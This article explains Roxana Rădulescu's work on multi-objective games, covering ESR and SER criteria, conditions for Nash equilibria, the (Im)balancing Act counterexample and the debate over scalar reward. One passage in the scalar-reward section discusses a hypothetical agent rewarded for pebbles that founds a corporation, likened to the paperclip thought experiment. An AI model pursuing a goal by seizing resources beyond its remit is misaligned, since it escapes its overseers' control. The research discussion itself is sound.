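# Roxana Rădulescu on equilibria and optimisation criteria in multi-objective games

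## Games in which each player has several objectives

A multi-objective game is a mathematical model of several decision-makers who affect one another's results and who each care about more than one thing. Two commuters choosing between a taxi and a train, for example, both care about money and time, and the price one pays for the taxi depends on whether the other shares it. Game theorists usually describe what a player gets from an outcome with a single number, but in a multi-objective game the player gets a list of numbers, one for each objective. Roxana Rădulescu, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, studies what happens to the standard ideas of game theory when a list replaces the single number. The main one is the stable outcome, which every ordinary finite game has but some multi-objective games lack.

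### Payoff tables and Nash equilibrium

The basic model is the normal-form game, which has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions. Each player chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, and a table gives each player's payoff for every combination of actions. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2020), in *A Utility-Based Analysis of Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, illustrate it with Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each must swerve or drive on. In each cell of the game's payoff table, the first number is the row driver's payoff.

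| | Column swerves | Column drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Row drives on** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A player who always takes the same action plays a pure strategy. A mixed strategy chooses each action with a fixed probability, and the player evaluates it by its expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. If the column driver swerves with probability 2/3, the row driver's expected payoff is 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 2 = 4⅔ from swerving and 2/3 × 7 + 1/3 × 0 = 4⅔ from driving on.

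A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. Write π\* for such a set, π\*₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except player i, and pᵢ for player i's payoff. The condition is that

E[pᵢ(π\*ᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ)] ≥ E[pᵢ(πᵢ, π\*₋ᵢ)]

for every player i and every alternative strategy πᵢ. Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them one driver swerves and the other drives on: the swerver gets 2 and would get 0 by driving on, while the other gets 7 and would get 6 by swerving. In the third, both drivers swerve with probability 2/3. Each then finds the two actions equally good, as the sum above shows, and so has no reason to change the mix. Both drivers swerving for certain is not an equilibrium, even though it pays them 6 each, because either could move alone from 6 to 7.

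Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ, so whoever is losing always wants to turn a coin over. If both players toss their coins fairly, neither can do better by changing strategy. John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite normal-form game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise their actions. Designers of artificial agents often rely on this theorem because it guarantees that there is an equilibrium for a learning agent to find.

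### From one number to a payoff vector

A multi-objective normal-form game has players, actions and a payoff table, like an ordinary normal-form game, but each player's entry in a cell is a payoff vector, with one number for each of d objectives (d ≥ 2). The commuter example below comes from *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, a survey by Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019). A taxi costs 20 and takes 10 units of time, and two people who share it split the fare. A train ticket costs 5 and the journey takes 30. The payoffs list cost first and time second, with minus signs because commuters want less of both.

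| | Y takes the taxi | Y takes the train |
|---|---|---|
| **X takes the taxi** | X: (−10, −10), Y: (−10, −10) | X: (−20, −10), Y: (−5, −30) |
| **X takes the train** | X: (−5, −30), Y: (−20, −10) | X: (−5, −30), Y: (−5, −30) |

Some of these vectors are easy to rank. A shared taxi is better than a solitary one because it costs less and takes no longer. One vector Pareto dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. But neither the shared taxi nor the train dominates the other, so dominance doesn't determine whether a player gains by switching between them, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium depends on whether players can gain by switching.

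A utility function turns a payoff vector into one number that measures how much the player values it. The most common kind is linear, a weighted sum of the objectives. With a weight of 0.7 for cost and 0.3 for time, the shared taxi is worth 0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × (−10) = −10, the solitary taxi −17 and the train −12.5. Applying each player's utility function to every cell produces an ordinary game with single payoffs, known as the trade-off game. The same table of vectors can produce quite different trade-off games, depending on the commuters' preferences. If both commuters have the weights above, the game has two pure equilibria, both in the taxi or both on the train. With equal weights, the values become −10, −15 and −17.5, and the taxi is best whatever the other person does. With weights of 0.9 for cost and 0.1 for time, they are −10, −19 and −7.5, and both commuters take the train.

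A weighted sum fixes the exchange rate between objectives, but many preferences have no fixed rate. With equal weights of one half, the payoff vectors (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 2) are each worth 2. If utility is instead the product of the two entries, they are worth 0, 3 and 4, so the player wants balance and gets nothing from excelling at one objective while failing at the other. The product suits payoffs that are zero or positive, but it would not work for the commuters because two negative entries multiply to a positive number. Another nonlinear utility uses a minimum threshold. A commuter who must arrive within 15 units of time might assign 1 to any journey within that limit and 0 to any other. Both taxi outcomes are then worth 1 and the train 0, whatever they cost, and a journey of 16 is as bad as a journey of 30.

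### Judging compromises by their worth to users

Rădulescu's work follows the utility-based approach, which Diederik Roijers and colleagues set out in 2013 for problems with a single decision-maker. In this approach, the designer judges compromises between objectives by their value to the people who use the system. The designer first asks how users will value the results when the agents act on their behalf, then works out what the learning algorithm should produce. The rival axiomatic approach takes the set of all undominated solutions as the answer, regardless of what users want.

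Since the vectors are eventually reduced to single numbers, it is sometimes fine to convert them at the start and use ordinary methods. In their survey, Rădulescu and colleagues accept this but give three situations in which it is unsuitable. First, the utility may be unknown while the agents are still learning, as when the objectives are goods to be sold later at changing prices. Second, the utility function may be impossible to write down. A seriously ill patient weighing the chance of a cure against side effects can seldom state a formula covering every hypothetical trade-off, but may choose readily among a few concrete treatments. Third, the function may be known but nonlinear, and applying it in advance can make the problem too hard to solve. In the first two situations, Rădulescu and colleagues recommend computing a coverage set, a collection of solutions that contains a best one for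 every utility function the user might turn out to have.

Having several agents adds a further problem, because people value the same result differently. The survey's example is a group of friends who each send an agent to settle a joint holiday. The friends agree that cost, distance to the beach, hours of sun and nearby museums matter. They will all get the same holiday, but they disagree about which holiday is best.

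Much of the case for keeping payoffs as vectors rests on utilities that nobody can write down in advance. Yet Rădulescu (2024), in *The World is a Multi-Objective Multi-Agent System*, notes that most of the early theoretical results assume a known, nonlinear utility function for each agent. That is a reasonable place to begin, since judging whether a player gains from a change requires some definition of gain. But it means that the equilibrium results apply most directly when preferences are already specified.

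### Vector payoffs before Rădulescu

Rădulescu and colleagues trace games with vector payoffs to the statistician David Blackwell. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), he asked what a player in a repeated game can guarantee against any opponent, and found the conditions under which that player can force the average payoff vector towards a chosen convex region.

The same year, Shapley (1956) addressed equilibria in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation. He considered payoffs made up of things like men, ships and money whose relative values nobody can establish. Shapley and Rigby (1959), in *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*, published the result with a historical note by Fred Rigby on the practical problem behind it. Rigby's operations research group had tried to analyse a combat situation in which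 one side moved forces and the other hindered them. Each pair of strategies produced both a delay and some losses. An exchange rate between the two had to exist, because both would matter in the coming battle, but the group's attempts to estimate it "failed completely", so it solved the game under several arbitrary weightings instead.

Shapley defined stability without an exchange rate between objectives. At a strong equilibrium point, later called a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, no player acting alone can improve one component without worsening another. A weak equilibrium point rules out only changes that improve every component at once. Shapley then proved that the strong points are exactly the ordinary Nash equilibria of the games produced by giving each player a set of positive weights. The two players' weights may differ, so a game in which one player's gain in each component is the other's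 loss may no longer be zero-sum once the vectors are converted to single numbers.

When the weights are unknown, the set of equilibria is large. With two components, each player has one free weight, and the equilibria form a family with two parameters. Rigby thought such sets worth having, since they need not cover much of the strategy space and could narrow the argument about weights, but whether they do depends on the game. In the commuting game, any switch between taxi and train saves money but loses time, or the reverse, so all four cells are Pareto-Nash equilibria and the theory excludes none of them without utilities.

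Shapley also assumed that players respond linearly to mixtures of vectors, so a lottery over several payoff vectors is equivalent to their average. For example, a fair coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4) is equivalent to a certain (2, 2). This assumption is harmless for a player who adds up weighted payoffs, but it is much less obvious for one who values balance and multiplies the payoffs, because each result of the toss is then worth 0 while the certain (2, 2) is worth 4.

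Later writers mostly kept using weights. According to a review by Rădulescu and colleagues, Bergstresser and Yu mentioned nonlinear utilities in 1977 but analysed only linear ones. The review also cites a 1990 proof by Borm and co-authors that equilibria exist for two-person games with linear utilities, and a 2005 algorithm by Lozovanu and co-authors that runs through the possible weights and solves the trade-off game for each. With a weighted sum, scoring each outcome and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the outcomes and scoring the average, so nobody working with weights had to choose between the two methods. Game theorists generally averaged the scores, researchers on single learning agents generally scored the average, and few in either field explained why. Rădulescu asked what happens to equilibria when the utilities are nonlinear and the choice matters.

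### The survey, the papers and who led them

Rădulescu first raised it in a 2019 workshop paper with Patrick Mannion, Roijers and Ann Nowé. The same four wrote the survey, published in a journal in 2020. Its main contribution is a taxonomy that sorts problems by whether the agents all receive the same payoff vector (a team reward) or different ones, and by whose utility counts. The table gives the five resulting settings and the kind of solution the authors think suits each.

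| Payoff vectors | Whose utility counts | Example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | The team's | Agents working for one company | A coverage set |
| Shared | Each agent's own | Players on a joint quest in an online game who want different rewards from it | An equilibrium, or a coverage set to negotiate over |
| Shared | Society's | A road authority balancing traffic delays against maintenance costs | Payments that make honesty worthwhile (mechanism design) |
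| Individual | Each agent's own | The two commuters | An equilibrium, or a set of best responses |
| Individual | Society's | An auction that must also be fair | Mechanism design |

The sixth combination, individual vectors with a team utility, is excluded because agents who apply the same formula to different vectors still get different utilities. The equilibrium results in Rădulescu's work concern the cases in which each agent has its own utility, which are also the hardest. When vectors differ between agents, a joint plan can be undominated for one agent and dominated for another, so the agents cannot agree on which plans to discard.

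The 2020 equilibrium paper extends the workshop paper and shows that a Nash equilibrium may not exist. Rădulescu was again first author, and Yijie Zhang joined the original four authors. In *A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2020), a summary of the doctoral project, Rădulescu objected that researchers usually model utility as weights, although that assumption does not hold in many problems. The doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel followed in September 2021, according to the VUB Artificial Intelligence Lab.

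From then on, the main theoretical papers have a different first author, Willem Röpke, also in Brussels. Röpke wrote *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* (2021) with Roijers, Nowé and Rădulescu. Röpke was also first author of papers on communication and commitment between players, and of a 2023 paper connecting multi-objective games with games that have infinitely many actions. The final part of Röpke's doctoral dissertation, *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (2026), returns to that connection; Rădulescu was one of its three supervisors. The later theorems are therefore not Rădulescu's work alone, though the original question did not come from Röpke.

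After a postdoctoral fellowship in Brussels, Rădulescu moved to Utrecht University, whose *People* page lists the post as assistant professor in the Intelligent Systems group. Rădulescu makes the broadest case for this research in the 2024 paper, written for a session at ECAI, the European conference on artificial intelligence. It argues that most complex problems of social relevance, such as climate policy, traffic, taxation and infrastructure, involve both several stakeholders and several objectives that may conflict. Planning for a pandemic, for instance, means weighing deaths and illness against economic costs and social wellness. In a 2026 keynote abstract, *From Friction to Synergy*, Rădulescu similarly says that traditional reinforcement learning, which trains agents by trial and error with a numerical reward, often falls short because it collapses complex trade-offs into one number.

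The ECAI paper supports its claim about "most" problems with examples rather than a count, but the claim seems plausible given cases such as taxes and traffic. It is less clear how much existing theory helps with such problems. Rădulescu notes in the same paper that equilibrium analyses so far cover one-shot games, whereas a tax system or a road network changes as people act in it. She also notes that few algorithms can yet handle several agents and several objectives together in complex settings.

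## Choosing whether to score each outcome or the average outcome

When players randomise, each of them faces a lottery over payoff vectors. A utility function gives the value of a single vector, so the designer must also decide how to value the lottery. Expected scalarised returns (ESR) applies the utility function to every possible outcome and averages the scores. Scalarised expected returns (SER) averages the payoff vectors and scores the result. If outcome a has probability P(a) and yields the payoff vector p(a), the formulas are

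ESR: E[u(p)] = Σₐ P(a) × u(p(a))

SER: u(E[p]) = u(Σₐ P(a) × p(a))

The condition for a Nash equilibrium stays the same, except that each player now measures gains in ESR or SER, whichever they care about.

*On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* gives the example of a commuter who wants a balance of speed and comfort, with utility u(p₁, p₂) = p₁ × p₂. Suppose each journey yields (0, 2) or (2, 0) with equal chance. Either journey has a utility of 0, so the ESR is 0. The average vector is (1, 1), so the SER is 1 × 1 = 1. The ESR can also be higher than the SER. For a commuter who prefers extremes and has the utility p₁² + p₂², each journey has a utility of 4, so the ESR is 4, while the SER is 1² + 1² = 2.

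The two criteria agree for linear utilities, as the previous section mentioned, because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations:

E[w₁p₁ + w₂p₂] = w₁E[p₁] + w₂E[p₂]

With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the journeys (2, 0) and (0, 2) are worth 1.4 and 0.6. The average of these values is 1, which is also the value of the average journey, (1, 1). Rădulescu and colleagues prove that when utility is a weighted sum like this, the Nash equilibria are the same under both criteria.

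### When each criterion fits the user

For nonlinear utilities, Rădulescu and colleagues say in their survey that ESR is correct if the user cares about the payoff of a single play, and SER is correct if the user plays many times and cares about the average payoff. A user who plays many times may still need ESR. They give the example of two people who commute every day. One has a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time, which calls for SER. The other must be on time every day, which calls for ESR.

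The taxi and train example from the previous section shows what happens if a designer confuses these two commuters. Suppose the other traveller always takes the train, and that a journey of more than 15 units of time means arriving late. An agent that picks the taxi at random on three days in four is on time 75% of the time and cuts the average fare from 20 to 16.25. That suits the commuter with the budget, but the commuter who must never be late would be late one day in four.

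How many plays count as "many"? For the commuter who wants balance, the answer is easy to work out. If K of n journeys yield (2, 0) and the rest yield (0, 2), the average payoff is (2K/n, 2(n − K)/n), and its utility is 4K(n − K)/n². When the journeys are independent and the chances equal, the expected value of K(n − K) is n(n − 1)/4. The expected utility of the average is therefore

1 − 1/n.

This is 0 for one journey, which is the ESR value. It is ½ for two journeys and 0.95 for twenty, and it approaches 1, the SER value, as n grows. So the rule works well here, and SER is a reasonable approximation after a month of commuting.

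SER is less reliable for utilities with a threshold. The budget commuter's agent, for example, chooses the taxi with probability 3/4, so the expected rate of punctuality is exactly 75% and SER treats the target as met. But over 20 working days the commuter reaches 75% in only about 62% of months, and over longer periods that figure falls towards one half. An agent that saves as much money as it can while meeting an average target will tend to land exactly on the target, where SER is most misleading. Aiming slightly above 75% would solve the problem in the long run.

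### The shared gym

Different players in the same game may need different criteria. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* calls this a blended setting and illustrates it with a small gym in an apartment building. An athlete and another resident each choose between running and lifting weights. Each player's payoff lists the improvement in cardiovascular health, then the improvement in strength. Both benefit less if they have to wait for the same equipment.

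| | Athlete runs | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident runs** | Resident: (4, 1), Athlete: (4, 1) | Resident: (5, 1), Athlete: (1, 4) |
| **Resident lifts** | Resident: (1, 4), Athlete: (5, 1) | Resident: (1, 3), Athlete: (1, 3) |

The resident drops in occasionally and cares about each visit, so ESR applies. With the utility p₁² + p₂, running is worth 17 or 26 and lifting 5 or 4, depending on what the athlete does. The resident therefore always runs. The athlete trains regularly, wants balance over the whole programme and has the utility p₁ × p₂, applied to the average. Against a resident who always runs, the athlete gets (4, 1) from running and (1, 4) from lifting, and either one, repeated for ever, is worth 4. An athlete who runs with probability x has an SER of

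(1 + 3x)(4 − 3x),

which is highest at x = ½. The average payoff is then (2.5, 2.5), worth 6.25. The only equilibrium is for the resident to run every time and the athlete to split visits evenly.

If the designer of the athlete's agent uses ESR by mistake, the agent has no reason to vary the training, because running, lifting and every mixture of the two score 4. If it settles on running every time, the athlete loses 36% of the available utility. ESR can also mislead the designer about which outcome to aim for. The athlete can already get 6.25 with the resident on the treadmill, but the best cell in the table scores only 5, when the resident lifts and the athlete runs. A designer using ESR might therefore think it worthwhile to persuade the resident to lift.

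The number of workouts also matters. Over n independent workouts, the expected utility of the athlete's average outcome is 6.25 − 2.25/n, which is 4 for one workout and 6 for nine. The payoffs and utilities are invented, so the example shows that using the wrong criterion can reduce utility, but not how large the loss usually is.

A designer can also choose a criterion by accident. If the utility is unknown during learning, a natural approach is to have the agent record each strategy's expected payoff vector and apply the utility later. *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* points out that this amounts to SER. A coin toss between (0, 2) and (2, 0) leaves the same record as a guaranteed (1, 1), so the designer can't recover the ESR from it. If the user cares about single plays, the agent has to keep the whole distribution of outcomes.

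### The independence objection

Under SER, the commuter who wants balance oddly prefers a coin toss between (0, 2) and (2, 0) to getting either outcome for certain. Each outcome is worth 0, but the coin toss is worth 1 because SER scores the average outcome, (1, 1).

This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain the axiom with fruit. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. The coins differ only on heads, and there the apple is better. In general, for lotteries A, B and C and any probability p strictly between 0 and 1, A is at least as good as B if and only if

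pA + (1 − p)C is at least as good as pB + (1 − p)C.

The commuter is indifferent between a certain (0, 2) and a certain (2, 0). By the independence axiom, the commuter should therefore also be indifferent between a fair coin toss over those two outcomes and a certain (2, 0). But SER, which scores the average outcome, values the coin toss at 1 and the certain (2, 0) at 0.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences satisfy independence and three other axioms exactly when the person maximises the expected value of some utility function over outcomes. The other axioms are that the person can compare any two lotteries, has no cyclical preferences, and is indifferent between a middling prize and some lottery over a better and a worse one. ESR maximises expected utility by definition, but SER is equivalent to doing so only if its utility function ranks average vectors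 in the same order as some weighted sum would.

Bowling and colleagues make this point against a close relative of SER, in which an agent maximises one expected reward while keeping another above a minimum. To simplify their numbers, suppose an agent wants profit but must keep its expected safety score at 0 or more. It prefers a plan with profit 1 and safety 0 to a plan with profit 4 and safety −1, which breaks the rule. If each plan is mixed half and half with a third that has profit 0 and safety 1, the averages are (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0). Both satisfy the rule, so the agent now prefers the mix containing the second plan, reversing its earlier preference. They conclude that vectors of rewards can express more goals than a single reward can, but only by violating at least one axiom.

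Researchers disagree about whether that counts against the vectors or against the axioms. Bowling and colleagues themselves mention that the independence axiom met with scepticism when it was new. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that requiring a single reward to express every goal rules out values that cannot be compared or measured on a common scale, and that researchers should stay open to other ways of describing an agent's goals.

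A defender of SER doesn't need to reject the independence axiom, though. The commuter values the long-run average, so each outcome should be a whole year of journeys. Over 250 days, tossing a coin each morning to choose the journey has an expected utility of 0.996, while making the same journey every day has a utility of 0. A commuter who prefers the daily toss is therefore maximising expected utility in the ordinary way, with years as the outcomes. A single toss on 1 January that fixes the journey for the whole year has an expected utility of 0, as the axiom requires, because either result means the same journey every day.

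This is a good reply, but it covers fewer cases than the SER formula. The formula also assigns 1 to the toss on 1 January, because the expected vector is still (1, 1). The reply therefore works only if players randomise again at every play.

People who play repeatedly can also take the past into account. The commuter could alternate between the two journeys. Two days of alternation give exactly (1, 1), worth 1, whereas two coin tosses have an expected utility of ½. Similarly, the budget commuter could take three taxis and then a train, and would hit the 75% target every month. If everyone else sticks to a fixed mixture, these gains fade with time, because any long-run average that a player can reach by reacting to history is also the expected payoff of some fixed mixture. But the others can learn to anticipate a pattern, or reward and punish one another for earlier moves. The one-shot table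 leaves out such strategies, so an SER equilibrium describes only players who each repeat a fixed mixture, and not the other arrangements that repeated play might support.

### The dispute over scalar reward

Rădulescu took part in a broader argument about whether a single number can represent everything an agent should care about. It began when Silver, Singh and two colleagues, all then at DeepMind, proposed in *Reward is enough* (2021) that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. One simple reward may produce many abilities. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger in a complicated world needs perception to identify nuts, memory to find its stores and social skill to mislead thieves. They took reward to be a single number, which they thought could represent weighted combinations of objectives as well as attitudes to risk. They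 regarded learning with several objectives as a special case and expected a solution to the general problem to cover it.

Vamplew, Smith, Rădulescu and nine colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They reversed the point about generality, arguing that a single reward is a vector of length one, so methods for vectors cover the scalar case and not the other way round. They also objected that weighted sums can't select every reasonable compromise. For example, if the options are (4, 0), (0, 4) and the compromise (1.5, 1.5), then with any non-negative weights that add up to 1, one of the extremes scores at least 2 and the compromise scores 1.5. A user who multiplies the entries would pick the compromise, which is worth 2.25 against 0 for the others.

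That objection to weighted sums is sound, but a scalar reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum. If the designer knows the utility function and the user cares about single plays, the designer can put the utilities 2.25, 0 and 0 in the table and discard the vectors. The resulting table is the trade-off game, and it loses nothing under ESR. Silver and colleagues are right on this point, at least for one-shot games.

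Under SER with a nonlinear utility, the designer can't replace each outcome with a single number. The commuter values each journey at 0 and the coin toss between them at 1. No pair of numbers for the two journeys can reproduce this, because the expected value of the toss is never higher than the larger number. The designer would have to give every mixed strategy its own number, which would turn the game into one with infinitely many actions.

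Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a similar result for a single agent acting over many steps. Suppose a designer ranks the agent's possible policies by their expected totals on several rewards. A single reward that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce this ranking only if it is a weighted sum of the original rewards. This standard is demanding because the new reward must rank even the bad policies correctly. Skalse and Abate defend it by arguing that learning algorithms seldom find the best policy in complex environments, so the order of the others matters. If only the best policy counts, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) offers a trivial solution, giving a reward of +1 for the desired action in each state and −1 for any other. But the designer must already know what the agent should do, and the solution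 works only for policies that never randomise, because it can't make an even coin toss between two actions better than choosing either one.

Even ESR is harder to reduce to one number when there are several steps. If a user's utility is the product of the two total payoffs from a two-day trip, a payoff of (2, 0) on the first day adds nothing, but the same payoff on the second day, after (0, 2) on the first, raises utility from 0 to 4. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward equal to the increase in utility always works if the preferences satisfy the four axioms, but this reward may depend on the entire history. A reward that depends only on the latest step requires a fifth axiom about how preferences carry over time. Skalse and Abate find that such a reward can't express the usual risk-averse utilities across all possible histories at commonly used discount rates. So Silver and colleagues'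 claim that a scalar can represent attitudes to risk needs the qualification that the reward may have to depend on earlier steps.

Vamplew and colleagues' other arguments are practical and don't depend on what a scalar can express in principle. An agent that has learned about each objective separately can adjust quickly when the user's priorities change, and can explain which trade-off led to a bad decision. They also worry about safety. *Reward is enough* imagines an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects and goes on to develop technologies and found a corporation to get more. Vamplew and colleagues find this alarmingly similar to the thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips consumes all the world's resources. They would rather make safety an explicit objective. That seems sensible, though a designer can leave something important out of a vector as easily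 as out of a single reward, and they accept that their approach wouldn't guarantee control of a superhuman system.

Vamplew and colleagues also cite Rădulescu's work on games as evidence that having several objectives makes a fundamental difference, because a multi-objective game may have no Nash equilibrium even when every player knows all the utility functions. This evidence holds only under SER, because under ESR with known utilities the game is an ordinary single-objective game and Nash's theorem applies.

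## Checking whether a Nash equilibrium exists

Under ESR, every finite multi-objective game has a Nash equilibrium, whatever the shape of the utility functions. Rădulescu and colleagues prove this by applying Nash's theorem to the trade-off game, which uses only the utilities of the finitely many vectors in the table. An equilibrium therefore exists even if a player's utility is discontinuous, like that of the commuter who must be on time every day, whose utility jumps from 0 to 1 at the deadline.

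Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives*, extend the guarantee to games with several steps, in which the players' actions also affect the situation they face next. They work backwards from the last step and solve an ordinary finite game in every possible state. In their version, players score each step's payoff vector separately and add up the scores. The argument still works for users who care instead about the total from a whole trip, if the running totals count as part of the state so that players can react to them.

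Under SER there is no such guarantee.

### The (Im)balancing Act game

Rădulescu and colleagues prove this with a game they call the (Im)balancing Act. Each player chooses left, middle or right, and both receive the same payoff vector.

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| **Player 1: M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Player 1: R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

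Player 1 has the utility p₁² + p₂² and prefers extremes. Player 2 has the utility p₁ × p₂ and prefers balance.

Numbering the actions makes the proof short. Let L, M and R be 0, 1 and 2. Each cell then contains 4 minus the sum of the two actions, followed by the sum itself. If the players randomise and their average actions are x and y, the expected payoff vector is (4 − x − y, x + y). Each average can be any number from 0 to 2. Now write t = x + y − 2 for the imbalance, so that the vector is (2 − t, 2 + t). The players' utilities under SER are

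Player 1: (2 − t)² + (2 + t)² = 8 + 2t²

Player 2: (2 − t)(2 + t) = 4 − t²

Player 2 wants t to be 0 and can always achieve this by choosing y = 2 − x, so no pair of strategies with t ≠ 0 is an equilibrium. When t = 0, player 1 gets only 8 and can do better by switching to x = 0 or x = 2. Choosing x = 0 makes the size of the imbalance 2 − y, and choosing x = 2 makes it y. At least one of these is 1 or more, so player 1 can always get at least 10. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

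If the players take turns responding to each other, they cycle forever. Suppose player 1 plays L and player 2 plays R, which gives (2, 2). Player 1 switches to R and gets (0, 4), which is worth 16 to player 1. Player 2 then switches to L, which restores (2, 2). Player 1 goes back to L for (4, 0), and player 2 goes back to R, which returns them to their starting actions.

No pair of strategies is close to an equilibrium either. Player 1 can always gain at least 2 − 2t² by changing strategy, and player 2 can always gain t². For every t, at least one of these gains is 2/3 or more.

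Rădulescu and colleagues remove the middle action and find that the smaller game has no equilibrium either. The proof above also applies here, because players who can only choose 0 or 2 can still produce any average in between.

Under ESR, the original game does have an equilibrium. Player 2 always plays M, and player 1 plays L or R with equal probability. Every play then yields (3, 1) or (1, 3), worth 10 to player 1 and 3 to player 2. Neither player gains by switching, since player 1 would get 8 from M and player 2 would average 2 from L or R. In every cell, player 1's utility plus twice player 2's is 16, so their interests are exactly opposed and every ESR equilibrium gives them 10 and 3 respectively.

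The same strategies fail under SER because their average payoff is (2, 2), which gives player 1 a utility of 8, and player 1 would get 10 by playing L every time. Player 1 can be unpredictable under ESR and still get an unbalanced result on every play, but under SER mixing L and R balances the average payoff, so player 1 has to give up either unpredictability or an unbalanced result.

### Conditions that guarantee an equilibrium

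In 2022, *On Nash Equilibria in Normal-Form Games With Vectorial Payoffs* gave the first general guarantee for SER by rewriting the multi-objective game as a continuous game. In a continuous game, each player chooses from a closed and bounded set that may contain infinitely many options, and small changes in the choices cause only small changes in the payoffs. The paper treats each mixed strategy as a single option and uses its SER as the payoff. In the (Im)balancing Act, for example, the players choose the numbers x and y, and their payoffs are the two formulas above.

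A pure equilibrium of the continuous game is then an ordinary mixed equilibrium of the multi-objective game. This makes the missing equilibrium less surprising, since game theorists already knew that some continuous games have no pure equilibrium. Continuous games always have equilibria in which players randomise over their options. In the original game, however, this means drawing a mixed strategy at random and then sticking to it, which is a hierarchical strategy rather than an ordinary mixed one.

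Röpke, Groenland and colleagues (2023) show in *Bridging the Gap Between Single and Multi Objective Games* that the conversion also works in reverse if the continuous game's strategy sets are convex, meaning that they contain every mixture of their members. They use a table whose expected payoff vector lists the players' probabilities. If one player mixes two actions ½ and ½ and the other mixes ⅓ and ⅔, both receive (½, ½, ⅓, ⅔). The utility functions can then turn this list into any continuous payoffs. So every such continuous game without a pure equilibrium provides another multi-objective game without an equilibrium under SER, and the (Im)balancing Act is one of many such games.

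The guarantee requires every player's utility to be continuous and quasiconcave. A utility u is quasiconcave if a mixture of two payoff vectors is never worse than the worse of the two:

u(λv + (1 − λ)w) ≥ min{u(v), u(w)} for all λ between 0 and 1.

If the other players' strategies stay fixed, mixing two strategies mixes their expected payoff vectors in the same proportions. A player whose utility is quasiconcave over payoff vectors therefore also has quasiconcave preferences over strategies. An established theorem about continuous games then guarantees a pure equilibrium, which is a mixed equilibrium of the original game.

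#### Why the utilities must be quasiconcave

The (Im)balancing Act shows that a game may have no Nash equilibrium when even one utility is not quasiconcave. On a graph with axes x and y, player 2's best responses form the unbroken line y = 2 − x. Player 1's best response is x = 0 when y is below 1 and x = 2 when y is above 1. When y is exactly 1, x = 0 and x = 2 are equally good, and everything between them is worse. An equilibrium is a point where the two sets of best responses meet, but they never do here because player 2's line crosses y = 1 at x = 1, in the gap between player 1's best responses.

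When a player's utility is quasiconcave, the set of best responses has no such gaps. Any mixture of two best responses is at least as good as the worse of the two, so it is also a best response. If player 1 also used the product utility, every pair of strategies with x + y = 2 would be an equilibrium, giving each player a utility of 4.

The 2022 paper calls the condition sensible because it describes people who prefer a reasonable result on every objective to an extreme result on one. Economists often assume such preferences. This seems fair for many users, but a designer needs to check that the condition holds for the payoffs that can occur. The product of the payoffs is quasiconcave when they are zero or positive, but not when they can be negative. For example, (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have a product of 1, while their average, (0, 0), has a product of 0.

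In a blended setting, only the players who use SER need to meet the two conditions. An ESR player's expected payoff is linear in that player's own probabilities, so it is continuous and quasiconcave for any utility function. The theorem about continuous games therefore applies here too. In the (Im)balancing Act, switching only player 1 to ESR restores an equilibrium. Player 1 plays L and R with probability 1/2 each and gets 10, while player 2 plays M and gets 4.

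#### Why the utilities must be continuous

Rădulescu and colleagues note that threshold utilities are not continuous, and the 2022 theorem doesn't cover them. But an equilibrium still exists if each player cares only about a threshold on a single objective. If each player instead maximises the expected payoff on their objective, the result is an ordinary game, which has an equilibrium. This is also an equilibrium under the threshold utilities, because a player who misses the threshold there could not have reached it by changing strategy.

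A Nash equilibrium may not exist once a threshold on one objective is combined with a second objective. Suppose a courier chooses between a shortcut and the main road while a thief chooses where to wait. The courier earns 1 on the shortcut and 0 on the main road. Safety is always 0 on the main road. On the shortcut it is 1 if the thief is elsewhere and −1 if the thief is there. The courier's utility is average earnings if average safety is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. The thief wants to be on the same road as the courier as often as possible.

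The courier's utility is quasiconcave, because mixing two acceptable plans gives another acceptable plan that earns at least as much as the poorer one. But the courier never wants to mix the two roads. If the thief waits on the shortcut at most half the time, the courier's best response is to take the shortcut every time. If the thief is there more often, even occasional use of the shortcut breaks the safety rule, so the courier must always take the main road. There is no equilibrium, because the thief follows the courier to either road and the courier then switches.

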